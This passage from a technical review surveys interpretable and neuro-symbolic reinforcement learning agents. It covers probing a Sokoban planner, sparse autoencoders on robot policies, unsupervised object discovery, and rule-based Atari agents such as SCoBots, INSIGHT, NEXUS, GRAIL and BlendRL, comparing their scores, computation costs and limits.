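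They began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers stored for that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so the network had evidently already computed much of this information.

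Next, the researchers decoded the predictions for the whole board while the network was computing. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. The network sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

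A probe can find information that a network never uses, so in the last stage they changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added a probe's weights w to the numbers g stored for selected squares:

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

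| Layer | Agent takes long route | With random weights | Box takes long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a heat map provides, because the researchers predicted a whole sequence of actions and then produced it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network with the same design and could read its plans without probes. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares. Many channels stand for a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. They identified 59 such "path channels" among the network's 96. When they stopped these from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved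 dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The researchers also traced how the network builds a plan. Some weights start a path at each box and target, and others extend it by one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, as they had predicted from this account.

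Taufeeque and colleagues criticise probes because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Using the path channels for the agent's own movement, they changed its next action in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% using a probe. For box movements the difference was small (86.3% with the channels and 82.5% with a probe).

These studies support the case for unrestricted learning, since the network developed a search procedure without being given one, and its designers did not know it would. However, people chose the concepts for the probes, labelled the channels by inspecting them one by one, and could not interpret 21 of the 96. The network's memory also has the same layout as the board, which makes it easier to interpret than most networks. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but say it is still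 unknown whether agents learn to plan in general.

### Sparse autoencoders on agents

Most networks do not store one concept per channel. They represent more concepts than they have numbers, so each number contributes to many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them after training. It rewrites a layer's numbers x as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned collection, by minimising

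‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and αᵢ is the strength of feature i. The second term keeps most of the strengths at zero. A β-VAE looks for factors in images, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for the concepts that a trained network already represents.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) applied the method to large models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They named a feature after a concept from a fixed list only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active, and they checked the names on new recordings. They also *clamped* features, holding them at a high value while the robot moved. In one model, clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100% for 12 of 14 movement concepts.

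The features can distinguish causes of failure that look the same from outside. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for "closing next" is active but the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, Ahmed and colleagues attribute the failure to a premature decision rather than a wrong estimate of the bowl's position. In a second model, the named features detected failures about as well as the full set of internal numbers, with half as many false alarms.

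*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a game-playing agent and adds a third term to the objective. This term penalises features if a linear layer cannot reconstruct the agent's action scores from them, so it favours features that matter for behaviour. However, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that the features of robot policies are perfectly disentangled.

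### Agents that write out their reasoning

Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they act, so people can read an explanation without using probes or fitted rules. Bush and colleagues mention one example, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning and corrects itself in its written reasoning. But such text explains a decision only if it reflects how the model reached it, and it can omit factors that influenced the answer. Researchers can test for omissions by changing one detail of the task. If the decision changes but the written reasoning doesn't mention that detail, the explanation is incomplete.

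## Can an agent find its own objects and concepts?

The rule `pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X,Y)` explains an action only if `key` is true of keys and `samecolor` is true of things that share a colour. If the software that evaluates `key` also returns true for yellow floor tiles, the agent behaves differently even though the written rule is the same.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Emunds and colleagues, who built NEXUS, assume that accurate object detectors exist and point to general-purpose models that outline objects in real video with up to 90% accuracy. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, treat perception as the weak point of these agents and argue that performance drops significantly when the detector stays fixed while the policy learns.

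Most published agents don't have to find their own objects because they receive them ready-made. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents software that extracts a list of objects from Atari games. It can read the list from the game's memory, where the program keeps the position of the ball in order to draw it. A robot with a camera has no such memory to read. SCoBots use OCAtari's list, which Delfosse and colleagues call "quasi-perfect". NEXUS also receives its objects directly from the game.

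### Finding objects in unlabelled images

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a network called *SPACE* to find objects without labels. Like the β-VAE, it is a variational autoencoder, but each group of its latents has a role fixed by design.

1. *Divide.* The program divides the image into a grid of cells, each of which can represent at most one object.
2. *Locate.* For every cell, the encoder outputs whether an object is present, the position and size of a box around it, and its depth, which determines what is in front when two objects overlap.
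3. *Describe.* The program cuts out each box and encodes its contents as a vector.
4. *Redraw.* A decoder draws each object from its vector and puts it back in its box. A second module draws everything else as a few background segments.
5. *Adjust.* The whole network trains on the ordinary VAE objective.

The boxes are as easy to read as a hand-written list of positions, but the vectors that describe their contents are harder to read because no part of them has a label such as "key".

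SPACE depends on a preset expected object size. If this size is too small, the network may split one large object across several boxes, and if it is too large, the network may miss small objects. To discourage splitting, Lin and colleagues sometimes added a penalty for objects that touch the edge of their box. On Atari images, SPACE did better than two earlier methods that build a picture from full-size layers. Those methods either missed the moving objects or put them all into one layer, probably because the objects are small.

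Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) use no boxes in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A *slot* is a vector that can describe any object. The program fills several slots with random numbers and refines them in three rounds. In each round it scores every pair of slot and image region and turns the scores into attention weights, as Zambaldi's agent does for pairs of entities. But here each region's weights across the slots add up to 1, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others.

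Suppose the region with the blue key scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, and the region with the door scores 0 and 2. The key's region gives 88% of its weight to A and 12% to B, and the door's region does the reverse. A small recurrent network then updates slot A with a weighted average of the two regions, which is mostly key. Slot A now resembles the key more closely. If its score with the key's region rises to 4 in the next round, it receives 98% of that region's weight.

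A decoder draws a separate picture and mask from each slot and combines them into one image. Training adjusts the whole system to reduce the error in that image. Locatello and colleagues tested slot attention on three collections of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. They scored how well its pixel groups matched the true objects, ignoring the background, with 100% being a perfect match. It scored 98.8%, 91.3% and 99.5%, although the last figure leaves out one poor training run. An ordinary network in place of the slot mechanism scored 60.4%, 60.3% and 25.1%.

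*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* is one of several works that use the word "disentangled" for such slots. 

This 2025 work's description fits the division between objects, but the training objective does not separate colour from position within a slot. The slots also come in random order, so slot A may hold the key in one image and the door in the next. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) adds that background noise can interfere with the slots and that learning from single images gives inconsistent results.

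Unlabelled images alone do not determine which factors a representation should separate, so every method that learns objects from them builds in an assumption about what an object is. *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (2022) assumes that objects move and that each object looks much the same from one frame to the next, which suits video games. Training with these assumptions improved the object representations of both SPACE and slot attention on Atari games enough for agents to learn from them.

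### From pixels to rules in Pong and Boxing

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) presents the first SCoBots that start from pixels. SPACE, trained with the two motion assumptions, finds the objects. A clustering algorithm sorts them into classes by their description vectors, and a tracking program matches them between frames. The usual hand-written functions then compute the relations. A network learns to play from these relations, and the ECLAIRE algorithm converts the network into if-then rules that vote on the action.

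The researchers tested each stage by replacing the learned objects with true ones from OCAtari. The table shows their best rule-based agents with learned objects, and the matching agents without one or both of these changes. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Objects | Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| learned | network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
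| true | rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| learned | rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| none (raw image) | plain deep network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, using learned objects lowered the network's score by about 2 points, and converting the network into rules lowered it by about 2 more. In Boxing, the corresponding drops were 28 and 13 points. The Pong result is also fragile. Grandien and colleagues tried four combinations of network size and number of relations, and the other three rule-based agents with learned objects had negative scores, meaning they lost on average.

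The detector did worst in Skiing, where it correctly found and classified about four in five objects and mistook many trees for the player. That mistake is especially harmful because the relation stage sorts objects by their distance from a key object, such as the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train a Skiing agent because the game's delayed reward makes it hard to learn even with accurate object detection.

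Their detector finds motion by comparing each frame with a typical background image, which a person checked for each game. A ladder that never moves is part of that background, so the detector cannot use motion to find it, even though BlendRL's rules for Kangaroo depend on ladders. The detector supplies only an object's position and class. The final rules are hard to read because there are many of them, they have long lists of conditions, and several with conflicting conclusions can apply at once.

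### Using reward to improve the objects

Grandien and colleagues train their agents' object detector before the policy, so the detector gets no feedback about which objects matter for the game. Luo and colleagues' system, INSIGHT, uses the reward to adjust the detector as well as the policy.

They first recorded about 10,000 frames per game from trained agents. Two large vision models trained by other researchers outlined and tracked the objects in these frames. A small network then learned to predict whether each object is present, where it is and how large it is.

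During reinforcement learning, a neural policy plays the game using the small network's internal features. A second policy, made of equations over the objects' coordinates, learns to imitate it. The reward signal also trains the perception network, and a separate term in the objective keeps its coordinates close to those from the vision models.

After 10 million steps, INSIGHT had a higher average score than a plain network of the same design in seven of nine Atari games, and a slightly lower one in the other two. When Luo and colleagues froze the perception network during policy learning, the score fell in all five games they examined in detail. They also measured the average error in the coordinates, as a percentage of the screen's width or height.

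| Game | All objects, frozen | All objects, refined | Objects in the equations, frozen | Objects in the equations, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| BeamRider | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 12.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Space Invaders | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.8 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that reward improves the coordinates of the objects that matter to the policy. This is plausible, but the last two columns may not cover the same objects. Agents without equations have no score for policy-relevant objects, which suggests that each agent's equations determine which objects are scored. Part of the improvement could then come from equations that use objects the network already locates well.

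On Freeway, the agent scored 32.7, above the human score of 29.6, even though its coordinates were wrong by almost 15% of the screen on average. A variable named after a car in such equations may therefore help the policy without giving the car's position.

### Tests with simulated detection errors

Two groups tested how their agents cope with imperfect object data by adding errors to perfect data. Delfosse and colleagues hid each object with a probability of 5% and shifted positions at random, typically by about 3 pixels. The neural version of SCoBots learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues did not report this test for the decision trees, the readable version.

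Emunds and colleagues made NEXUS miss 10% of detections and added noise of the same size. A missed object kept its previous position instead of disappearing, to imitate a tracking program. When the noise appeared only after training, all agents did much worse in Seaquest, though the two versions of NEXUS with rules still rescued relatively many divers. When the agents also trained with noise, NEXUS performed only slightly worse. In Kangaroo, noise after training improved the scores of all agents.

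These tests probably underestimate the problem. Delfosse and colleagues chose their error rates to match published results for SPACE with motion training, and the noise made no noticeable difference in some games, including Boxing. But when Grandien and colleagues used the real detector in Boxing, the network's score fell from 93 to 65. Random errors average out over several frames, but repeated errors, such as regularly labeling a tree as the player, do not. Neither noise test included objects of the wrong class.

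### Learning what "left of" means

Even if an agent detects every object perfectly, it still needs to know what the relations between them mean, and this varies by game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the relation matters most while the flags are still further down the slope, because the player has to steer before reaching them. BlendRL needs separate hand-written code for each case. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) replaces this code with small networks that learn the meaning from play.

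Each network receives the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. Reward alone cannot guarantee that the result fits the name, since an agent could swap "left" and "right" throughout and still play well. The researchers therefore asked a language model, either GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, to write a generic version of each relation as code. The training objective to be minimised is

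L = L_BlendRL + (1 − γt/T) · c · L_CA,

where L_CA measures the disagreement between the learned relation and the generic one over a grid of 49 × 49 offsets. If the generic version gives 1 at some offset and the learned one gives 0.1, the penalty there is −ln 0.1 = 2.3. The number c sets the strength of this guidance, t is the current training step and T is the last one. With γ = 1, the guidance fades to nothing by the end.

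The agent cannot easily learn the relations and the weight of each rule together, because it needs to know one to judge the other. Shindo and colleagues therefore trained the relations first, in games without enemies, with fixed rule weights and rewards only for major goals. The table gives the average scores at this stage. The figures for hand-written code come from the earlier BlendRL paper.

| Source of the relations' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
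|---|---|---|
| hand-written code | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's code, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's code, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| reward, guided by GPT-4o's code | 3,540 | 874 |
| reward, guided by Claude's code | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, reward and a language model together nearly matched the experts' code, but neither was enough alone. In Seaquest, reward alone did almost as well as the best combination. In Skiing, learning improved on Claude's code (−5,021 against −5,388) but not on GPT-4o's (−5,253 against −5,171).

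The researchers then froze the relations and trained the rest of the agent in the full games. In Kangaroo, GRAIL guided by Claude scored highest, with 8,155, but reached the young kangaroo only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with its hand-written relations. In Seaquest, BlendRL scored highest, with 4,706, but never rescued all six divers. GRAIL guided by GPT-4o did so about once per episode.

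Maps of the learned relations show that many had adapted sensibly. "Left of the flag" in Skiing covered a diagonal area uphill of the flag, and "close to an enemy" in Seaquest stretched sideways, the direction in which enemies move. Others no longer matched their names. In some Kangaroo agents, `left_of_ladder` was true when the player stood beside a different ladder on another platform. `on_ladder` tended to be true near the top platform even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top gives such a large reward.

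A person who reads "go right if left of the ladder" would not suspect either error. The errors would not show up in the training figures, because performance in Kangaroo improved as the relations moved further from the language model's version. L_CA can therefore rise because a relation has adapted to the game or because it has lost its meaning. Shindo and colleagues found the faulty relations by looking at the maps, and report that such relations usually appear when the guidance is too weak.

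### Concepts written by language models

Language models can do much of the writing that symbolic agents require. GRAIL needed only one prompt per game, and the researchers used the first code that ran. But in Kangaroo, as the table above shows, the agent scored less than a third as much with this uncorrected code as with the experts' version. GPT-4o and Claude both wrote a `left_of_ladder` that makes sense as a definition of "left" but doesn't fit the game's layout. GPT-4o's version covered nearly the full width of each floor but too little height, while Claude's covered nearly the full height but stopped too close to the ladder.

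GPT-4o's drafts for NEXUS contain similar errors of scale. Its rules for Kangaroo treated a monkey as a danger only within a distance of 1, while the researchers' final rules use distances of 35 and 50 pixels. Its climbing reward gave 0.1 for every step in which the player moved up, with no penalty for coming down, so an agent could have collected it by jumping on the spot. The researchers replaced it with a reward that depends on the change in height and penalizes staying on the lowest floor.

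People still have to look for such mistakes. Emunds and colleagues rely on manual inspection and describe automatic checks as future work. The expert therefore checks definitions instead of writing them, which still requires knowledge of the game.

Language models can also introduce errors when they explain a finished policy. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the equations of a Pong agent and a description of each coordinate. GPT-4 correctly identified the most influential variables and revealed that the agent relied more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball. But it misjudged how the agent's own paddle was moving, possibly because the predicted coordinates fluctuated. Some of its general claims about the policy also did not clearly follow from the equations.

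### What people still supply

| System | Objects | Relations available | Meaning of the relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots | game memory | people | people |
| End-to-end SCoBots | learned from images and motion | people | people |
| INSIGHT | existing vision models, refined by reward | none, only coordinates | – |
| NEXUS | game state | GPT-4o, edited by people | GPT-4o, edited by people |
| GRAIL | game memory | language model | learned, guided by a language model |

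Agents can find a few moving objects in simple games without labels, and in Pong they can play well using rules built on those objects. Training on reward can also adapt the meaning of a spatial relation that a person has already named. No system in the table learns which objects and relations matter from pixels and reward alone and produces rules that a person can read without further interpretation. Baugh and colleagues' agents came closest, but people had to interpret the predicates the agents learned.

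The DoorKey rule needs concepts and properties that these methods do not yet supply. GRAIL's networks receive only the offset between two objects, so they could not learn `samecolor` from any amount of play. Grandien and colleagues' detector does not output colour as a property. Its motion signal also cannot detect a key before the agent picks it up, because the key lies still until then.

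## What the structure costs in score, computation and range of tasks

An agent given every object and relation it needs may still play worse than a plain deep network. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is. Delfosse and colleagues, who built SCoBots, conclude that agents with readable concepts perform on par with plain networks, and Luo and colleagues conclude the same about INSIGHT. Shindo and colleagues, who built BlendRL, argue that purely symbolic agents are limited in what they can learn, because subtle movements are "challenging, if not impossible" to express in rules.

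The disagreement comes partly from differences in task size. Readable structure has only small drawbacks in Pong because the game has three moving objects. These drawbacks grow with the number of objects, relations and conditions, at a different rate for each kind of structure.

### How the costs grow

A logical agent needs facts about which relations hold between which objects. With n objects there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so r directed relations give r · n(n − 1) possible ground facts. With five relations, ten objects give 450 possible facts and twenty objects give 1,900. A program can easily evaluate that many at every step.

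Applying the rules takes more computation because the program has to try every way of assigning objects to a rule's variables. Veronese and colleagues give the number of assignments as Nᵛ for N objects and v variables. Their full DoorKey rule for picking up a key has two variables and four conditions, the fourth being that the agent is carrying nothing. With ten objects, the program makes at most 10² × 4 = 400 checks. A rule with four variables and four conditions would need up to 40,000. Veronese and colleagues keep the number small by using short rules about the few objects in view.

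Finding the rules takes the most computation. If a rule may use any four of 50 candidate conditions, there are (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ 24 = 230,300 possible rule bodies for each action. Allowing a fifth condition raises the number to about 2.1 million. NUDGE avoids most of this search by adding one condition at a time and keeping only the best rules. If it keeps ten rules per round, it scores at most 50 + 490 + 480 + 470 = 1,490 candidates. However, it may discard a condition that helps only in combination with another.

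The guided search in NUDGE also found better rules. Delfosse and colleagues compared NUDGE with a version that accepted candidate rules without guidance from a trained network. The unguided version performed worse, even though it had 40 rules in the game Loot and 30 in 3Fishes, while the smallest NUDGE agents had 8 and 6.

Self-attention needs no search, because nobody has to list the relations. With 100 entities, it computes 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights per head, so an agent with four heads in each of two blocks computes 80,000 weights per move. A graphics processor (GPU) handles this quickly, but a person can't read that many numbers for every move.

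A disentangled vector grows only linearly with the number of objects. Ten objects, each described by its column, row and colour, need 30 latents. Training the encoder is difficult because each added factor multiplies the number of possible scenes. Higgins and colleagues tested the β-VAE on 737,280 images, produced by varying five factors (shape, size, rotation and two coordinates). Two such shapes in one picture would produce about 544 billion combinations, so an encoder has to separate the factors after seeing only a tiny share of the possible pictures. If people supply labels to fix what each latent represents, 30 factors in 1,000 images require 30,000 labels. The number of images an encoder needs depends on the scene and the method.

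### Scores beside those of plain networks

The table below lists average scores from 16 Atari games. SCoBots and the plain PPO network beside them trained for 20 million frames. INSIGHT and its own plain network trained for 10 million steps. "Guided" means people removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Plain PPO | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | BlendRL | INSIGHT's plain network | INSIGHT | NUDGE |
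|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Input* | pixels | objects | objects | pixels and objects | pixels | pixels | objects |
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | – | – | – | – |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | – | – | – | – |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | – | 28.7 | 32.7 | 21.4 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 12,619 | – | – | – |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | – | 20.4 | 20.9 | −7.2 |
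| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 4,204 | 1,805 | 2,666 | 0 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | – | – | – | – |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | – | – | 3,541 | – | – | – |
| BeamRider | – | – | – | – | 3,868 | 3,828 | – |
| Breakout | – | – | – | – | 260 | 410 | 3.4 |
| Enduro | – | – | – | – | 677 | 844 | 2.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | – | – | – | – | 2,737 | 3,043 | – |
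| Qbert | – | – | – | – | 17,879 | 16,979 | – |
| Space Invaders | – | – | – | – | 1,185 | 1,233 | 80 |

The unguided SCoBots agents scored higher than the plain network in seven of nine games, though some of the differences are small. The comparison favours SCoBots because they received a nearly perfect list of objects from the game's memory, while the plain network had to learn to interpret the images as well as play within the same 20 million frames. The result shows that an agent can play these games well using readable concepts, but not how SCoBots would compare with a network that received the same list.

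The scores also depend on the game settings. Delfosse and colleagues used a newer version of the Atari software, which repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. They also turned off reward clipping, the common practice of limiting the size of rewards during training. With the older software and clipping, their plain network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, far above any SCoBots score in those games. They did not test SCoBots under the older settings, so the size of the advantage under those settings is unknown.

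Human guidance didn't always help, as the guided agents scored lower than the unguided ones in Boxing and Tennis. Delfosse and colleagues list Boxing among the games in which SCoBots slightly outperform deep agents, but only the unguided version does so.

BlendRL had the most help, since it received pixels and objects as well as rules written by GPT-4o. Its comparison with plain PPO in Kangaroo is also doubtful. Shindo and colleagues trained BlendRL on a modified game with no falling coconuts and a repeating first level. But their PPO scores for Kangaroo and Seaquest probably come from the ordinary games, since they match those in the SCoBots paper to the decimal place.

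BlendRL's performance relative to humans also depends on which human score is used. Shindo and colleagues report that it reaches 94.7% of human performance on Seaquest, based on a human score of 4,425. The SCoBots and INSIGHT papers give the human score as 20,182, which would put BlendRL at about 21%.

NUDGE's results seem to support Shindo and colleagues' view that rules alone limit an agent. NUDGE used the same rules as BlendRL but no neural policy, and it scored 3,058 in Kangaroo, 64 in Seaquest and 122 in Donkey Kong. But the researchers had left punching, shooting and jumping out of GPT-4o's instructions, so part of NUDGE's gap with BlendRL comes from missing rules, which someone could add.

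In another of their tests, however, performance fell by about half in both Kangaroo and Seaquest when they replaced BlendRL's readable blending rules with a network.

The INSIGHT comparison is the fairest of the Atari comparisons, because both agents received pixels and had the same network design. INSIGHT still had an advantage, because large vision models were used to train its perception network to locate objects before it began to play.

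Luo and colleagues also trained a network that chose actions from the predicted coordinates alone. It scored lower than the plain network in six of nine games, with scores of 1,614 against 3,868 in BeamRider and 718 against 1,185 in Space Invaders. This is the most direct evidence that making a network act through a readable representation can limit learning. Luo and colleagues conclude that coordinates are not expressive enough for learning by trial and error, which is why INSIGHT leaves exploration to its neural policy.

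Most of NUDGE's low scores in the table come from Luo and colleagues, who adapted rule templates designed for Asterix to other games. These scores mainly show how badly a logical agent does with unsuitable templates. In the NUDGE paper, where experts supplied the rules, Delfosse and colleagues report the Freeway score and a score of 6,259 in Asterix. They compared both with DQN results from a 2016 paper instead of training a DQN themselves.

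NUDGE's developers made a fairer comparison in their own logic games, where all agents received objects as input. In a hard version of one game, Loot, the agent has to collect keys, open the matching chests and then leave through an exit. NUDGE scored 9.2 and the plain network 8.4, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.2, so the two performed about equally well. Emunds and colleagues also gave every agent the same object lists, but in their comparison NEXUS outperformed the plain networks.

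These results show that the wrong structure can greatly lower scores, but they don't support a general claim that readable structure does. Most of the published advantages over plain networks depend partly on better inputs. The plain networks were also modest baselines. Agent57, a deep agent from 2020 that Shindo and colleagues cite, had already outperformed the human benchmark on Atari with far more training.

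### Training and running time

Delfosse and colleagues measured how long each agent took to train on 20 million frames. The times below are in hours and minutes.

| Game | SCoBots, guided | Plain network | SCoBots, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5:42 | 10:55 | 7:41 |
| Kangaroo | 6:01 | 10:43 | 21:21 |
| Seaquest | 8:53 | 10:51 | 25:12 |
| Mean of nine games | 7:35 | 10:47 | 12:27 |

The unguided SCoBots take roughly three times as long in Kangaroo and Seaquest as in Pong, because those two games have many more objects and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. The program computed the relations one after another on a CPU, so moving this work to a GPU could save much of the time. The plain network, whose input is always an image of the same size, takes nearly the same time in all three games, although its times across all nine games range from 8:07 to 12:08.

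In Seaquest, people removed all the relations and the objects' colours from the guided agent's input. Training took about a third as long, and the score more than doubled. Irrelevant concepts evidently slowed training and lowered the score, but removing them requires someone who knows which ones are irrelevant.

These times also leave out the work of finding objects in an image, since SCoBots read them from memory. Luo and colleagues measured how long several agents took to process one state of Pong:

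| Agent | Time per state |
|---|---|
| INSIGHT | 2 ms |
| Plain network | 2 ms |
| Network using slot attention | 40 ms |
| Network using SPACE | 50 ms |
| NUDGE | 60 ms |

An Atari game shows 60 frames per second, so an agent that acts on every fourth frame has 67 ms for each decision. All five agents are fast enough to play, but their differences in speed matter in training. Processing 10 million states one at a time would take a 2 ms agent about 5.6 hours and a 60 ms agent almost seven days. NUDGE receives its objects ready-made, so its slowness comes from the reasoning. Shindo and colleagues report that its memory use also grows with the square of the number of relations and objects, and they replaced its reasoning program with one whose memory use grows only linearly.

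NUDGE needs a trained neural network before it can search for rules, and the timings above do not include that training. The same applies to the decision trees in SCoBots, which imitate a trained network.

Newer simulators reduce some of these drawbacks. *JAXtari* (2026) presents versions of Atari games that programmers rewrote by hand to run entirely on a GPU. The state of each game already contains the positions and speeds of its objects, so researchers don't need to extract them from an emulator's memory, and a list of objects takes the least computation to output. One GPU can run thousands of copies of a game at once. Together, these changes make experiments on object-based agents much easier to repeat.

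Fast simulation is also available to agents that don't use objects. *Octax* (2025), which presents another set of GPU-based arcade games, notes that the existing simulator EnvPool reaches up to a million ordinary Atari frames per second on high-end hardware. At that speed, 20 million frames take 20 seconds. The plain network in the SCoBots experiments processed only about 515 frames per second on average, training included. A faster simulator also doesn't help a robot find objects in camera images.

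### When rules save experience

Rules can also reduce how much experience an agent needs. Garnelo and colleagues' 2016 prototype learned a game with random layouts while a DQN was still performing at chance. More recent work uses rules to guide the training of an ordinary network.

Veronese and colleagues add such guidance to a DQN. When the agent explores, each action that a rule recommends gets weight ρ, the designer's level of trust in the rules, and every other action gets weight 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8 and one recommended action out of five, the agent chooses that action with probability 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5, compared with 0.2 if it chose uniformly at random.

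When the agent acts on what it has learned, it multiplies each Q-value by 1 + εw, where w is the action's weight and ε is the current exploration rate. For example, the network might estimate 0.50 for an action the rule recommends, with weight 0.8, and 0.60 for another action, with weight 0.2. At the start of training, ε is 1, so the values become 0.50 × 1.8 = 0.90 and 0.60 × 1.2 = 0.72, and the agent chooses the recommended action. Once ε has fallen to 0.3, the values are 0.62 and 0.636, so it chooses the action with the higher network estimate.

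The DoorKey rules came from Hazra and De Raedt's agent, which had learned them in a 5 × 5 grid with one key. Veronese and colleagues used them in 8 × 8 grids with up to four keys and 16 × 16 grids with one or two. With one key in the 8 × 8 grid, the rules made little difference. With two or four keys, the guided agent earned more than twice the return of an ordinary DQN. In a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, every method they tried did poorly. Consulting the rules added 1.3% to 5% to the training time, for example, eight minutes on a run of 2 hours 46 minutes.

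*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* tests two ways of guiding PPO with similar rules. One raises the probability of recommended actions as the agent acts. The other only adds a term to the training objective that favours agreement with the rules. In the 16 × 16 grid with four keys, only the agent with raised probabilities came close to the best possible return after up to 100 million training steps. The agent with the extra term did best on delivery and patrol tasks in an office grid, although it learned more slowly at first.

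Rules can also make learning worse. In WaterWorld, the agent must touch moving balls in a fixed order of colours. The rules covered only the sequence from red to green, while the harder tasks added other sequences. On the first of these tasks, the PPO agent with the extra objective did worse than ordinary PPO. A high, constant weight on the rules also tended to suppress exploration in all the environments.

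Veronese and colleagues likewise found that too much trust in the rules reduced the return, and the formula for exploration shows why. If the rules recommend the wrong one of five actions, the agent still tries the right one in 12.5% of its exploratory moves when ρ is 0.8, but in only about 1% when ρ is 0.99. When ρ is 0.5, every action has the same weight, so the rules do not influence exploration.

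These experiments mostly tested sensible but incomplete rules. Nobody deliberately supplied false ones, such as a rule to pick up the nearest key, so the results give little evidence of how well an agent would recover from them. The final agent is still a neural network.

### The range of tasks

Readable agents have worked mainly in blocks worlds, grid worlds and Atari games. NEXUS also learned to play Crafter, the survival game. INSIGHT learned to drive in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where it had a higher success rate than plain networks:

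| Training steps | INSIGHT | Plain network | Network using only coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 17% | 7% |
| 2 million | 42% | 19% | 21% |
| 5 million | 63% | 49% | 41% |

INSIGHT's success rate was more than twice the plain network's after one million steps but only about 1.3 times as high after five million. This suggests that its structure and pre-training helped it learn faster early on. The experiment ended too early to show whether the plain network would catch up.

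Researchers have used disentangled and compact states with simulated and real robot arms, but neural networks still chose most of the movements. Decision trees that control simulated robots are harder to build well. Ringer and Tokic's tree for a running robot, for example, earned little more than half the reward of the network it imitated.

Some limits come from the form of the representation. Delfosse and colleagues note that a list of objects does not describe a maze, so SCoBots would need another kind of concept for Ms. Pac-Man, and they suggest adding a path-finding program. INSIGHT's equations can't express the logical operations that some reasoning tasks require. Such extensions may be easy, but a person has to notice that they are needed.

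Plain networks have succeeded at a much wider range of tasks than any readable agent. Acharya and colleagues list victories over the best human players of Go and StarCraft II, the discovery of faster ways to multiply matrices, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. By late 2026, language models trained this way also work as general-purpose agents.

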